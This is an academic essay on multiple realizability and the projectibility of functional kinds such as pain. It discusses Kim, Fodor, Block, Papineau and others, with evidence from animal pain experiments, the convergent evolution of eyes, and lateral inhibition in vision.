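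Functional kinds make the difficulty worse, because new realizers keep turning up. A pharmacologist in 1930 could in principle have drawn a random sample of all the sleeping drugs then in existence. It would have contained barbiturates and older remedies such as chloral hydrate, but no diazepam, which went on sale in 1963. The sample would have supported a prediction about diazepam only if there was some reason to expect a new drug that causes sleep to resemble the old ones in other ways.

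## Pain, and whether a common psychology can span different nervous systems

Kim discussed jade to reach a conclusion about psychology. He granted, for the sake of argument, that pain has many realizers, but argued that no single science of pain could cover them all. He also argued that an experiment on human pain would provide no evidence about pain in a creature with a different kind of brain.

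Practical decisions depend on inferences about pain from one species to another. Drug companies test painkillers on rats before giving them to people. In 2022 the British Parliament passed an animal sentience law that covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters as well as vertebrates. It did so after a review of evidence that relied partly on how these invertebrates behave when injured.

### From jade to pain

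In the standard example of a functionalist definition, which Marian David repeats in *Kim's Functionalism* (1997), an organism is in pain if it is in some internal state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes groans and winces. Kim calls the full pattern of causes and effects H and supposes that three physical states fit it: N₁ in humans, N₂ in reptiles and N₃ in Martians.

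1. To be in pain is to have some property that fits H.
2. N₁, N₂ and N₃ are all the properties that fit H.
3. So to be in pain is to have one of N₁, N₂ and N₃.
4. To have one of them is simply to have N₁ or N₂ or N₃.
5. So pain is the property of having N₁ or N₂ or N₃.

Fodor had already denied that lists of this sort are kinds, so by Kim's reasoning he must deny it of pain too.

Kim considers the possible law that "sharp pains administered at random intervals cause anxiety reactions." Even if psychologists had thoroughly confirmed this law in people, Kim argues, that would not be a reason to expect it to hold for Martians. The law holds for people because of how the human brain is wired, and Martian brains are wired differently.

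This does not show that the law fails for Martians. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch keep time by different mechanisms, but we know that watchmakers build both to keep time. Kim argues that without some such link, the human results alone give us no evidence about Martians.

He notes in a footnote that some functionalists define a mental state by its place in a complete psychological theory. If that theory includes the law that sharp pains cause anxiety, a creature whose apparent sharp pains never made it anxious would not be in pain, so the law would hold for every creature in pain. Functionalists gain little from this, because instead of asking whether Martian pains cause anxiety, they would have to find out whether Martians have pains, and the human results don't help with that either.

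### The argument from causal powers

Kim's second argument does not use the analogy with jade. It has three premises.

- **The Physical Realization Thesis.** A mental state occurs in a system when, and only when, suitable physical conditions are present. The lawful relations among mental states hold because of lawful relations among the physical states that realize them.
- **The Causal Inheritance Principle.** If a physical state realizes a mental state on some occasion, that instance of the mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state.
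- **The Principle of Causal Individuation of Kinds.** Objects and events belong to one scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.

Most functionalists already accept the Physical Realization Thesis. Kim defends causal inheritance by considering what would follow if it were false. When somebody burns a hand and pulls it back, a state of the nervous system makes the muscles contract. If the pain had some further power, it would have to move the arm in a way that no physical state accounts for. Kim expects physicalists to find this intolerable, because they usually hold that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

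All human pains have the causal powers of N₁, so they belong to one kind. Martian pains have the powers of N₃, which by hypothesis is a different causal kind, so they belong to another. Kim concludes that no causal kind contains both, so pain in general is not a scientific kind. He thinks this argument is closely related to the one from jade, since causal powers involve laws, and laws are generalizations that can be projected.

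In *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), McClamrock found an ambiguity in the step about grouping. Causal inheritance may show that *some* way of classifying pains by their causes and effects separates human from Martian pains, but Kim needs the much stronger claim that *every* such classification must separate them. McClamrock argues that this stronger claim is false, because scientists often classify things by some of their causal powers and ignore the rest. Astronomers classify orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore their chemical composition, since a lump of ice and a steel satellite on the same path take the same time to go round the Earth. In a running computer program, a variable may move between fast memory and disk, compressed or uncompressed, and programmers still treat it as one variable.

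Kim's own principle allows for this, because it makes things share a kind *insofar as* their powers are similar, and any two realizers of pain have at least the powers that H requires. So McClamrock is right that the argument doesn't rule out a general psychology of pain, but he hasn't shown that there is one. He concedes that there may be no interesting causal classification that includes both jadeite and nephrite and excludes everything else, and his argument doesn't establish whether pain is more like jade or more like an orbit.

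### Salt, sugar and the powers that realizers share

Several philosophers, including Sydney Shoemaker, Jessica Wilson and Lenny Clapp, explain realization in terms of shared causal powers. On their subset view, a physical property realizes a mental property when the mental property's causal powers are a subset of the physical property's. Towl, in *The Subset View of Realization*, illustrates this with C-fibres, thin nerve fibres whose firing philosophers traditionally use as a stand-in for whatever realizes human pain. C-fibre firing can cause groaning and avoidance, and it can also drive a current through an electrode. Only the powers to cause groaning and avoidance belong to pain. A Martian state could have those two powers without any power like the electrical one.

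The subset view respects causal inheritance, since it gives pain no powers beyond those of its realizers. Kim himself later wrote that the powers of a mental state are identical with, or "perhaps, a subset of", those of its realizer. But the view does not solve the problem of projection. If pain consists of powers A and B, we know without experiment that every pain has A and B, because nothing without them would count as pain. An experiment is useful when it reveals a further power, C, in human pain, and the subset view gives no reason to expect C in Martian pain.

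Towl illustrates the difficulty with common salt and sugar. Both dissolve in water, so they share a causal power, but water pulls the sodium and chloride ions of salt apart, while sugar molecules separate from one another and stay whole. Chemists recognise no kind called salt-sugar. Towl calls the resemblance a coincidence and such groupings "spurious kinds".

The example supports the subset view more than Towl allows. Salt water conducts electricity well and sugar water does not, so someone who had studied only salt would wrongly expect sugar water to conduct well too. But they could correctly predict that sugar lowers the freezing point of water, because that effect depends mainly on how many dissolved particles there are and very little on what they are. Effects that follow from being dissolved, whatever the substance, carry over. Anxiety may carry over in the same way if it follows from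 having a state that does the job of pain, but it will not if it follows from some detail of human nerve cells.

Towl suggests that powers form a genuine property by tending to occur together, so that finding some of them is evidence for the others. Either a shared internal property or a shared process of production can explain why they occur together. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Gene Witmer, all the products of a certain company may sell well, although its refrigerators and telephones have little physically in common. Towl adds that neural networks trained on the same task, with similar inputs and outputs, may come to resemble one another despite differences in size and arrangement. He offers this account only as a sketch, and it leaves open which processes make which powers occur together.

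### One psychology for each kind of body

Kim proposed that psychology reduces to physical science piecemeal, which he called local reduction, rather than concluding that it is a pseudo-science. A local reduction of human psychology needs bridge laws that hold only for humans, of the form "if something is human, it is in pain if and only if it is in state N₁". With enough of these, one could derive the laws of human psychology from the laws of the human nervous system. Reptilian psychology would need other bridge laws. Even if humans and reptiles happened to obey the same psychological laws, those laws would have a different explanation in each case.

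On this view, anyone who wants a psychology of all creatures can join the separate psychologies together, but Kim's advice is to "be careful, above all, with your inductions." He allows us either to treat pain itself as a disjunctive property or to say that we have a concept of pain to which no single property in the world corresponds. The second account is compatible with people being in pain, just as there are tables although there are no scientific laws about tables as such.

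Block asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains. Kim replies that both fit the pattern H, and that functionalists cannot consistently offer more, because their central claim is that mental states have no inner essence.

A harder question for Kim is how widely each psychology can apply. He begins with one for each species, but the brains of two people differ, and one person's brain changes with age and injury. Kim answers that neuroscientists search for the neural basis of mental states in humans because they believe, probably with good reason, that human brains are similar enough. If they were not, he adds, each person would still have a psychology that reduces to his or her own neurobiology. Block considers still narrower kinds. If human pain has several realizers, there may still be Ned-pain, and if Ned-pain has several, there may be Ned-pain-now.

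Nobody could learn anything about other people from a science of Ned-pain-now. Every psychologist projects across brains that differ somewhat, judging that the differences do not matter for the result in question. Kim accepts this for human beings. The same kind of judgement seems possible across people and dogs, or people and octopuses, though it will often be less secure.

Projection can fail even among mammals. Substance P is a chemical messenger that many pain-sensing nerve cells release, and it acts on a receptor called NK1. Drugs that block this receptor reduced laboratory animals' reactions to painful stimuli, so several companies tried them on patients, but they did not relieve pain. Ray Hill reviewed the failure in *NK1 (substance P) receptor antagonists: why are they not analgesic in humans?* (2000). Morphine, by contrast, works in both rats and people. Kim's advice to be careful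 is therefore sound, but between two fairly similar species, some findings about pain can be projected safely while others cannot.

### Does a long list explain anything?

Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, points out that in papers from 1978 to 1990 Kim was the chief advocate of using long lists of realizers to reduce psychology to physical science. In this disjunctive move, if pain always goes with N₁ or N₂ or N₃, the reductionist can use that statement as a bridge law. Kim turned against the idea in 1992 because of his argument about confirmation.

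Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith had resisted the move for another reason, arguing in 1991 that such lists cannot figure in laws because they do not explain. In their example, Mary walks down the street because she wants an ice-cream cone and believes she can buy one there. We learn nothing useful from being told instead that anyone in physical state P₁ or P₂ or P₃, and so on, will move along a certain path.

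Jaworski replies that the "or" is not what makes the explanation unsatisfying. A single description of the neurons firing and the muscles contracting in Mary's legs contains no "or" and is just as unsatisfying. A long list of possible motives, on which she may want ice cream, or wish to mislead spies, or hope to see Pedro the ice-cream man, is not obviously unsatisfying. The physical vocabulary is what seems out of place. But if physical vocabulary alone disqualified an explanation, no explanation in physics would qualify.

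Jaworski also doubts that our everyday interest in people's motives is the right standard. He imagines aliens giving us a physical theory that predicts everything our own theories predict and more, with fewer basic principles. He thinks we might be content with it even if we didn't intuitively understand how it worked. He concludes that the reply from explanation probably fails.

His criticism is convincing, and it also shows that the reply misses Kim's objection. That objection is about whether observations of Mary support predictions about somebody else, and a description can satisfy our curiosity about Mary without settling that. A defender of general psychology has to show that such predictions are justified.

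### Fodor's reply, and what he could not explain

Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 by distinguishing closed lists from open ones. He held that nothing could be jade except the substances that are jade in the actual world, so the list "jadeite or nephrite" is complete. The list of realizers of pain is open, because a creature with a silicon brain could be in pain even if none ever has been. Fodor thought Kim's argument depended on overlooking this difference.

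Block thinks the difference helps Kim. Kim can list every physically possible realizer, whether or not it exists, and pain will then occur, as a matter of natural necessity, exactly when one of the listed realizers does. An open list looks even harder to project over than a closed one, since a gemmologist who has studied only jadeite has one other mineral left to check, while a psychologist who has studied only humans has an unknown number of possible nervous systems left and cannot describe most of them.

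Block is right about projection. But the list of realizers is open-ended, which makes it clearer that a reason for projecting over pain must apply to realizers nobody has encountered. It therefore cannot consist in having examined those on the list one by one.

According to Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Fodor's second answer was that confirmation depends on how one describes a class, so "pain" may be projectible although the equivalent list of realizers is not. Sober's objection to treating the two differently applies here too.

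Fodor needed to explain why different mechanisms produce similar regularities, and he admitted that he could not. He wrote that enormously complicated events at the smallest scale somehow "converge on stable macro-level properties", but he also wrote, "I don't even know how to think about why." He suggested that the question was about as hard as why there is anything at all.

Loewer argues that Fodor's position makes the puzzle worse. He distinguishes two ways economics or psychology might be independent of physics. On the light version, these sciences have their own concepts and methods, but physical facts and laws determine everything they describe. On the metaphysical version, their laws are facts about the world that physics does not determine. Loewer thinks that Fodor, when pressed, chose the metaphysical version. He recalls a story Fodor liked to tell, in which God gives the angels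 a list of psychological laws and tells them to use whatever physics they like to make the laws come true.

Loewer objects by imagining two worlds with the same physical facts and physical laws, where Gresham's law is an additional basic law in only one of them. Fodor agrees that every payment consists of physical events and that physics leaves no gaps, so people in both worlds hoard the same coins. The same things would also have happened in both worlds if a government had acted differently, since the physical facts and laws settle that too. The only difference Loewer can find is in what would happen if the laws of physics were different, which no experiment could reveal, so the additional law is superfluous.

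He makes a similar point about evidence. Suppose two scientists differ only in that one believes in additional laws. They will project the same generalizations from the same observations, with the same success.

Anyone who shares Fodor's assumptions about physics should find this argument persuasive. Both scientists still project successfully, so the argument does not undermine projection itself. But it shows that one cannot justify a projection by declaring that a special law covers all the realizers, because to know that the law covers Martians, one would already need a reason to expect them to behave like us. Loewer infers that the explanation must lie within physics, and he looks for one similar to statistical physics' explanation of the behaviour of heat.

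Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, argues that special sciences really are independent of more fundamental ones, and that a reductive explanation can show why, which Fodor found mysterious. His example is the nerve signal, which does not depend on how individual ions cross the cell membrane. This is a good model for an answer to Fodor, but it explains why we can ignore differences among ions within a single type of mechanism, and the differences between a human brain and an octopus's are much greater.

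### Shocks, anxiety and crayfish

Psychologists have tested something very like the law about pain and anxiety that Kim used as an illustration. Martin Seligman, in *Chronic Fear Produced by Unpredictable Electric Shock* (1968), gave shocks to rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Rats that heard a warning signal before each shock learned to stop pressing only during the signal. Rats that received shocks without warning stopped pressing altogether and developed stomach ulcers. Christian Grillon and colleagues, in *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events* (2004), found that human volunteers startled more strongly at a sudden noise while waiting for shocks that could come at any moment than while waiting for shocks that a signal announced.

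Rats and people are both mammals, and their brains have much the same parts. Crayfish are a more demanding test because their nervous system is a chain of small clusters of nerve cells, with a brain at the front that has no cortex. Pascal Fossat and colleagues, in *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin* (2014), adapted a standard test for rodents. A rat in a raised, plus-shaped maze tends to stay in the two arms that have walls, but spends more time on the exposed arms if given a drug that relieves anxiety in people. The crayfish maze was underwater, with two dark arms and two lit ones.

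Crayfish prefer the dark, but undisturbed animals also explored the lit arms of the maze. Crayfish given a series of electric shocks avoided the light, and the level of serotonin, a chemical messenger, rose in their brains. After Fossat and colleagues injected them with chlordiazepoxide, the anxiety drug sold as Librium, the shocked crayfish explored the lit arms again. Serotonin injections made unshocked crayfish avoid the light, and chlordiazepoxide reversed that effect too.

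The experiment supports a version of Kim's law in an animal whose brain is very unlike ours. It does not support his exact wording, because it did not compare shocks at random intervals with shocks at regular ones. It also does not show that a crayfish feels anxious. A functionalist would count the behaviour as the right kind of evidence, but the maze tests only a few of the effects that anxiety has in people.

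Insects give similar results. Farhan Mohammad and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors*, studied fruit flies, which tend to keep close to the walls of an enclosed space. Stress and changes to the flies' serotonin signalling and GABA receptors, the type of receptor on which secobarbital and diazepam act, had effects on wall-following that matched those of comparable treatments in rodents. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered bees a choice between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when both held equally rich sugar solution, but used them more as the solution in the unheated feeders became weaker, weighing harm against reward as people do.

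Robyn Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, injected octopuses with dilute acetic acid in one arm. They groomed the injection site and avoided the chamber where they had been kept after the injection, even if they had preferred it before. A local anaesthetic stopped the grooming, and injured octopuses came to prefer a chamber where they had received it. Uninjured octopuses did not, so the anaesthetic was not attractive in itself.

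Evidence on crustaceans is more mixed. Stuart Barr and colleagues (2008), in *Nociception or pain in a decapod crustacean?*, brushed acid or alkali on one antenna of a prawn. The prawns groomed that antenna and rubbed it against the tank, and did so less after a local anaesthetic. Sakshi Puri and Zen Faulkes (2010), in *Do decapod crustaceans have nociceptors for extreme pH?*, tried strong acids and alkalis on a crayfish and two other species of shrimp and prawn. They saw no such reaction, and recordings from the antennae showed no nerve cells that responded specifically to the chemicals. The species may differ, or the earlier result may be unreliable.

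### Inherited parts and shared needs

These similarities may be due to common descent, which would favor Kim's view. Vertebrates, crustaceans, insects and octopuses have inherited related versions of many molecules from an ancestor that lived more than half a billion years ago. If that is why crayfish behave like rats, the experiments show that the realizers are more alike than philosophers supposed, not that a law about pain holds across different realizers.

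This is almost certainly why chlordiazepoxide works in crayfish. The drug acts on a receptor for GABA, and crayfish have receptors of the same family. Their ancestors never encountered the drug, so natural selection cannot have favoured animals that it calmed. The role of anxiety doesn't require a creature to respond to the drug either. As with secobarbital and diazepam, the shared receptor explains the shared effect. Fossat and colleagues interpret their findings as a sign that evolution has conserved several of the underlying mechanisms. The local anaesthetic that worked on octopuses blocks nerve-cell channels, which are also very old.

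The same molecule may not have the same effect in different species. Serotonin made crayfish avoid the light, but doctors treat human anxiety with drugs that raise the level of serotonin between nerve cells. These drugs can increase anxiety in the first days of treatment. Someone projecting from crayfish to humans would have expected them to do harm.

The avoidance of exposed places may have a different explanation. An animal that has just been hurt is probably in a dangerous place, and hiding is often a good response whatever kind of brain the animal has. Block says something similar about Kim's law. He thinks that if evolution has linked random sharp pains with anxiety in us, there is some reason to expect the same link in other evolved creatures capable of both. The philosopher David Papineau offers this kind of explanation for why different mechanisms have similar effects.

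Block warns that such stories are easy to invent, since somebody with enough imagination can usually find a reason why selection would favour a trait and another why it would not. For example, selection might make pain distracting because an animal that attends to its pain will try to remove the cause, but a person with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear had better not attend to the ankle. People also shift their legs when a position becomes uncomfortable without thinking about it, which suggests that pain can prompt a response without attention.

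Heightened wariness after an injury helps an animal stay alive, at least in squid. Crook and colleagues (2014), in *Nociceptive sensitization reduces predation risk*, gave some squid a minor injury to one arm and put them in a tank with black sea bass, which hunt them. The fish went for injured squid more readily than healthy ones, and injured squid began their defensive manoeuvres sooner. Other squid received an anaesthetic when they were injured, which prevented the lasting increase in sensitivity but had worn off by the time of the test. These squid were not unusually wary, and fewer of them survived than of those injured without anaesthetic.

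Squid respond to injury only partly as mammals do. Crook and colleagues showed in *Squid have nociceptors that display widespread long-term sensitization* that squid, like mammals, have nerve cells that respond to injury and become more sensitive after it. In mammals the change is strongest near the wound, but in squid it was almost as strong on the opposite side of the body. The squid's nerve cells also responded to crushing and pinching but not to heat. A physiologist who knew only mammals could have correctly predicted that an injured squid would become more sensitive, but would have wrongly expected the change to be much weaker far from the wound.

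Block describes a feature of human pain that we should not expect to find in creatures with different nervous systems. In the Second World War, American airmen in unpressurized aircraft felt pain in teeth that dentists had worked on without a local anaesthetic. The air in their sinuses expanded, which stimulated the lining of the nose and revived the old pain. Selection is unlikely to have favoured this, since hardly any of our ancestors flew. If it is a by-product of how human nerves are arranged, Block says, we should expect it only in creatures that inherited that arrangement from an ancestor we share, though the chance of finding it elsewhere is not zero.

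It is uncertain how much of the resemblance between a frightened rat and a shocked crayfish is inherited. Their common ancestor was probably small, with a simple nervous system, and nobody knows whether it already hid after being hurt. If it did, both animals may have inherited the behaviour along with the molecules. Otherwise, the two lineages evolved the behaviour separately, partly from the same inherited molecules.

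Kim's Martians would be the cleanest test because they share no ancestor with us. We would have no reason to expect Librium to calm them. If they had evolved among predators, we would have some reason to expect them to become wary after injuries they could not foresee, but only as much reason as we have to think that separate lineages tend to solve the same problem in the same way.

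## Eyes, and what natural selection makes alike

Eyes are useful evidence of how often separate lineages evolve the same solution to a problem. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Eyes to see*, a summary of a lecture on evolution, animals have evolved the camera eye at least seven times and the compound eye at least four times. A camera eye has a single lens that projects an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, while a compound eye has many small lenses. Octopuses and people both have camera eyes, but their last common ancestor probably had at most patches of light-sensitive cells.

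David Papineau and Ned Block appeal to natural selection to explain why we can project over organs such as eyes although their mechanisms differ. Their critics reply that selection guarantees only that eyes see, which we already knew.

### Three kinds of eye

In a human eye, light first passes through the cornea, the clear front surface, which does about two-thirds of the focusing. The lens behind it does the rest, and a ring of muscle changes the shape of the lens to bring near objects into focus. The image falls on the retina, where the light-sensitive cells, the rods and cones, point away from the light. The nerve fibres that carry signals to the brain run across the front of the retina and leave through a single gap in it. The gap has no rods or cones, so each eye has a blind spot about ten times as wide as the full moon.

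An octopus eye also has an iris, a lens and a retina. Its cornea has water on both sides and so hardly bends light, which leaves nearly all the bending to the lens. The octopus focuses by moving this ball-shaped lens towards or away from the retina, as most fish do. The light-sensitive cells face the light and their fibres leave from behind, so an octopus has no blind spot. This difference from vertebrates arises in the embryo, where a vertebrate's retina grows out of the brain and an octopus's forms from the skin.

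A honeybee's eye has about 5,000 units called ommatidia, each with a tiny lens over its own small group of light-sensitive cells. Each unit points in a slightly different direction. The bee can't adjust its focus and doesn't need to, because lenses this small keep objects sharp at almost any distance.

| Property | Human | Octopus | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What forms the image | Cornea and one lens | One ball-shaped lens | About 5,000 small lenses |
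| How the eye focuses | Changes the shape of the lens | Moves the lens | Does not adjust |
| Light-sensitive cells | Rods and cones, which develop from a hair-like cilium | Cells with a brush of microvilli, tiny fingers of membrane | Cells with microvilli |
| Effect of light on the cell's voltage | More negative | Less negative | Less negative |
| Blind spot | Yes | No | No |
| Pigments for daylight vision | Three | One in most species | Three, including one for ultraviolet |
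| What the pigments consist of | A protein called opsin, with a relative of vitamin A | The same | The same |

The octopus's eye resembles ours in its optics and the bee's in its photoreceptor cells. All three animals inherited opsin from a common ancestor, so their shared opsin is not evidence that selection makes separately evolved eyes alike. The similar optics of octopus and human eyes are better evidence.

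### What one eye reveals about another

Light spreads out when it passes through an opening. As a result, no ordinary eye can separate two points that are closer together than an angle of roughly

θ = λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D the width of the opening. For green light, λ is about 0.0005 millimetres. A human pupil 2 millimetres wide gives a limit of 0.00025 radians, or about a seventieth of a degree. A bee's lens, 0.025 millimetres wide, gives 0.02 radians, or slightly more than one degree. Anyone who has learned this from human eyes can safely apply it to the bee, and to animals nobody has yet examined, because it depends on the nature of light.

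The formula also limits the size of eye that an animal can usefully have. In a compound eye shaped like part of a ball of radius R, neighbouring lenses point in directions that differ by an angle of D/R. There is little point in making this angle much smaller than the blur of each lens, so a well-designed eye has D/R roughly equal to λ/D, which means that

R = D² / λ.

For the bee this gives a radius of 1.25 millimetres, which is about right. To see 60 times as sharply, about as well as a person does, the bee would need lenses 60 times as wide and an eye with a radius 60 × 60 = 3,600 times as large, or 4.5 metres. Large animals with sharp sight therefore cannot have compound eyes of this design. The Edinburgh lecture extends this reasoning beyond the Earth and predicts that any alien astronomers will have camera eyes. That is too confident, since scallops and large telescopes form images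 with curved mirrors. But the prediction is a projection to creatures with unknown cells and chemistry, and the part that rules out the bee's design is sound.

Lenses that work under water are alike in a more surprising way. A uniform ball with a refractive index n times that of water focuses light n/(2(n − 1)) radii from its centre. Even for a ball of very dense protein, with n at about 1.14, that distance is about 4 radii, which would make the eye large and the image dim. In the 1880s the physicist Ludwig Matthiessen measured fish lenses and found that the distance was about 2.5 radii. A uniform ball would need an n of 1.25 to match this, and no lens protein comes close. Fish lenses are densest at the centre and become less dense towards the edge, so light bends all the way through them. This also removes most of the blur that a uniform ball produces. Octopus and squid lenses have the same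 design and nearly the same ratio of focal length to radius, although their proteins have a different origin, an enzyme that helps clear poisons from cells.

Someone who had studied only fish could therefore predict the gradient in an octopus's lens and roughly where its retina lies. But they would also wrongly expect the octopus to have a blind spot.

### Papineau on selection and coincidence

Papineau starts from a puzzle about functional kinds. If bodily damage leads to one state in mammals and to a physically different state in octopuses, it looks like a coincidence that both states make the animal withdraw. Kim concluded that seeing mammals withdraw does not justify expecting octopuses to do the same. Fodor expected it but could not explain why.

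Natural selection would explain the coincidence. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a mechanism that makes it withdraw when damaged. The animal is more likely to survive, so the mechanism spreads, whatever it consists of. In another lineage, a different mechanism with the same effect spreads for the same reason. The two mechanisms share this effect because neither would have spread without it. Papineau extends the explanation to learning and culture, where people keep a habit or technique because of its results.

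This basis for induction does not require a common mechanism. It supports two laws about pain that Godman quotes from Papineau: damage causes pain, and pain causes the animal to avoid the source of the damage. Both laws should hold for an evolved creature from another planet if it has anything that evolved to do what pain does for us.

Godman objects that the explanation covers only the effect that selection favoured. She thinks anything else mammal pain and octopus pain have in common would be accidental. Pain would then fail her test of multiple projectibility, which requires the members of a scientific kind to be alike in several respects. Someone who has examined one moth's wing can infer a good deal about other moths' wings but much less about an eagle's, because moths and eagles evolved wings separately. Papineau concedes that selected kinds may fail such a test, but does not think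 this is decisive.

Mark Couch reached a similar conclusion about eyes in *Functional Properties and Convergence in Biology* (2005). He observes that biologists make sweeping claims about convergence in general discussions of evolution but are often more cautious in their specialized work. We can group all eyes as light receptors, but Couch finds it "hardly informative" to learn that they all respond to light. Vision scientists want generalizations that explain many facts about eyes, and he thinks very few of these hold for all eyes.

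Couch is right about light receptors as a whole, since an earthworm's skin has them but forms no image. Projection has better prospects in a narrower class. Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, notes that the zoologists Michael Land and Dan-Eric Nilsson reserve the word "eye" for organs that help to build a spatial image. Every such organ has to sort light by direction, and has to be larger to form a sharper image. For camera eyes that work under water, one can also predict the lens's shape, gradient and focal length. The lens ratio is neither part of the definition of an eye nor an accident, a possibility that Godman's argument does not allow for. She does mention that separately evolved wings may all have to satisfy some design constraints, but does not develop the point. Block's account of projection depends on constraints of this kind.

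### Teacups, pens and the Disney Principle

Block's Disney Principle is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but Block points out that anything that really thinks needs more structure than a teacup has. He also suggests, while admitting it is a guess, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think, because it would lack the necessary structure. The limits for eyes are easier to find. Part of an eye must let light through without scrambling it, and few of the materials in an animal's body are transparent enough.

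Block argues that selection alone, like learning and design, produces only superficial similarities. Children learn fractions in different ways and end up with much the same understanding. Pens differ in material and mechanism, but no manufacturer makes one that dissolves in ink. There are no deep laws of pens because there are so many ways to make one. The laws of nature allow only a few ways to do a harder task, such as forming an image, so selection must produce one of them. Block compares these ways to channels. Lineages that evolve along the same channel will resemble each other in ways that go beyond the shared function, so his account is more promising than Papineau's.

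Selection, learning or design working within these limits produces features that Block calls D properties, for "design" and "Disney". Features that come from the peculiarities of one realizer are realization properties. The gradient in a fish's lens is a D property, and the blind spot is a realization property. We should expect D properties in creatures built differently from us, and realization properties mainly in our relatives.

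Block's examples of realization properties come from pain and touch. One is the toothache that airmen felt when the air in their sinuses expanded. Another is that some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when somebody touches their cheek, and the positions match so closely that one can draw a map of the fingers on the cheek. The brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the face lie close together, and he gives the standard explanation that signals from the cheek spread into the hand area once the hand's signals stop. More recent brain scans of people before and after amputation have cast doubt on this spread. But on any explanation the effect depends on how human nerves happen to be arranged, so it gives us little reason to expect the same in a creature whose nerves are arranged differently.

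The distinction is useful only if we can tell which properties are which, and as Block warned about pain and distraction, adaptationist stories are easy to invent. Many biologists, for example, have called the backward-facing photoreceptors of the human retina a mistake that evolution could not undo. Others argue that the arrangement keeps the cells close to the tissue that nourishes them, or saves space in the small eyes of young fish. Both views sound plausible, but on the second, one might have predicted that octopuses would have blind spots too.

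Block answers that we often don't need to know whether selection favoured a feature. If every workable eye of a certain kind must have some feature, we can project it whether it is an adaptation or a by-product of selection (a "spandrel"). This helps where we understand the physics as well as we do for lenses. Nobody has worked out an equivalent of the ball-lens formula for pain or anxiety, so we have to guess from the few lineages we can compare.

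### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that multiply realized kinds face a dilemma. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't make them two realizations of a corkscrew. A waiter's corkscrew, which works as a single lever, and a winged one, which uses gears, do pull corks differently, but they seem to have nothing else in common except that they remove corks.

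Shapiro generalizes from such cases. If the supposed realizers share the properties that enable them to do their job, there is really only one realizer. If they don't, they will have few laws in common, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls the remaining laws "numbingly dull". One of his examples is that both camera eyes and compound eyes enable animals to see.

Weiskopf accepts that the mechanisms differ but denies that there will be few shared laws. He compares mammals with the horseshoe crab, whose compound eyes have about a thousand units each. When a surface changes gradually from dark to light, people see an extra-dark stripe where the change begins and an extra-bright one where it ends. These stripes, called Mach bands, don't correspond to anything on the surface. The usual explanation is lateral inhibition, in which each active unit in the eye weakens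 the signals of its neighbours.

In a simplified calculation, each unit's output is its own input minus a tenth of the input to each of its two neighbours.

| Input | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 7 | 16 | 24 | 33 | 32 |

The surface continues at 10 on the left and at 40 on the right. The output dips to 7 just before the slope and peaks at 33 just after it, although the input has no dip or peak.

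Horseshoe crabs and mammals produce this pattern with different parts. In the crab, branches of the nerve fibres from neighbouring units form a tangle that looks almost random, and they inhibit one another with the chemical histamine. In mammals, a separate layer of horizontal cells with highly specific connections provides much of the inhibition, partly with the chemical GABA and partly through direct electrical contacts. Engineers have built lateral inhibition into silicon chips, which use no chemical messengers. A drug that blocked histamine and GABA would disrupt both animals' eyes but not the chip.

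The standard explanation of Mach bands may be wrong. Weiskopf mentions an objection by the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa that simple inhibition also predicts bands at sharp edges, where people do not seem to see them. The rule used in the calculation has this fault, since its output would still dip on one side and peak on the other if the input jumped straight from 10 to 40. Weiskopf replies that both animals would still share lateral inhibition, and that whatever does explain the bands probably has several realizers as well. Separately, recordings from the crab's nerves cannot show that the crab experiences stripes.

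The crab undermines Shapiro's inference from different mechanisms to few laws in common. But it is less clear that the shared law is about eyes. As Weiskopf says, lateral inhibition also occurs in human touch and hearing, so we could reasonably expect it wherever many adjacent sensors receive similar signals. The kind that supports the projection is closer to "array of sensors" than to "eye", much as many silicates turned out to share jade's hardness.

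Godman has a different objection to the functional kinds Weiskopf proposes. She says that generalizations about such a kind follow deductively from the model that defines it, unlike discoveries about horses. The calculation partly supports her, because anything that follows the subtraction rule must produce a dip and a peak. But Mach bands are not obvious from the definition of lateral inhibition, and only experiments could show that horseshoe crabs have it.

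### Blind selection

Alex Rosenberg attacks the other side of the dilemma, that realizers may turn out to be alike in the ways that matter. In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001), he argues that natural selection acts on effects, so it cannot favor one structure over another that has the same effect. Random mutation keeps producing different structures, so over long periods any function is overwhelmingly likely to acquire realizers that work differently. Competition also makes realizers diverge, because when one lineage gains an advantage, its rivals and prey evolve responses that create new problems for it.

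Rosenberg's example is heredity. Biologists could once say that all genes consist of DNA. Then they found viruses with genes of RNA, which is at least chemically similar. Later they found prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, which pass on their shape to other proteins and contain no nucleic acid. Rosenberg expects any generalization that ties a function to a mechanism to accumulate exceptions in this way, though it may hold for millions of years first. The generalization that eyes form images with lenses already has exceptions. Scallop eyes form images with mirrors, and the nautilus, a relative of the octopus, sees through a pinhole.

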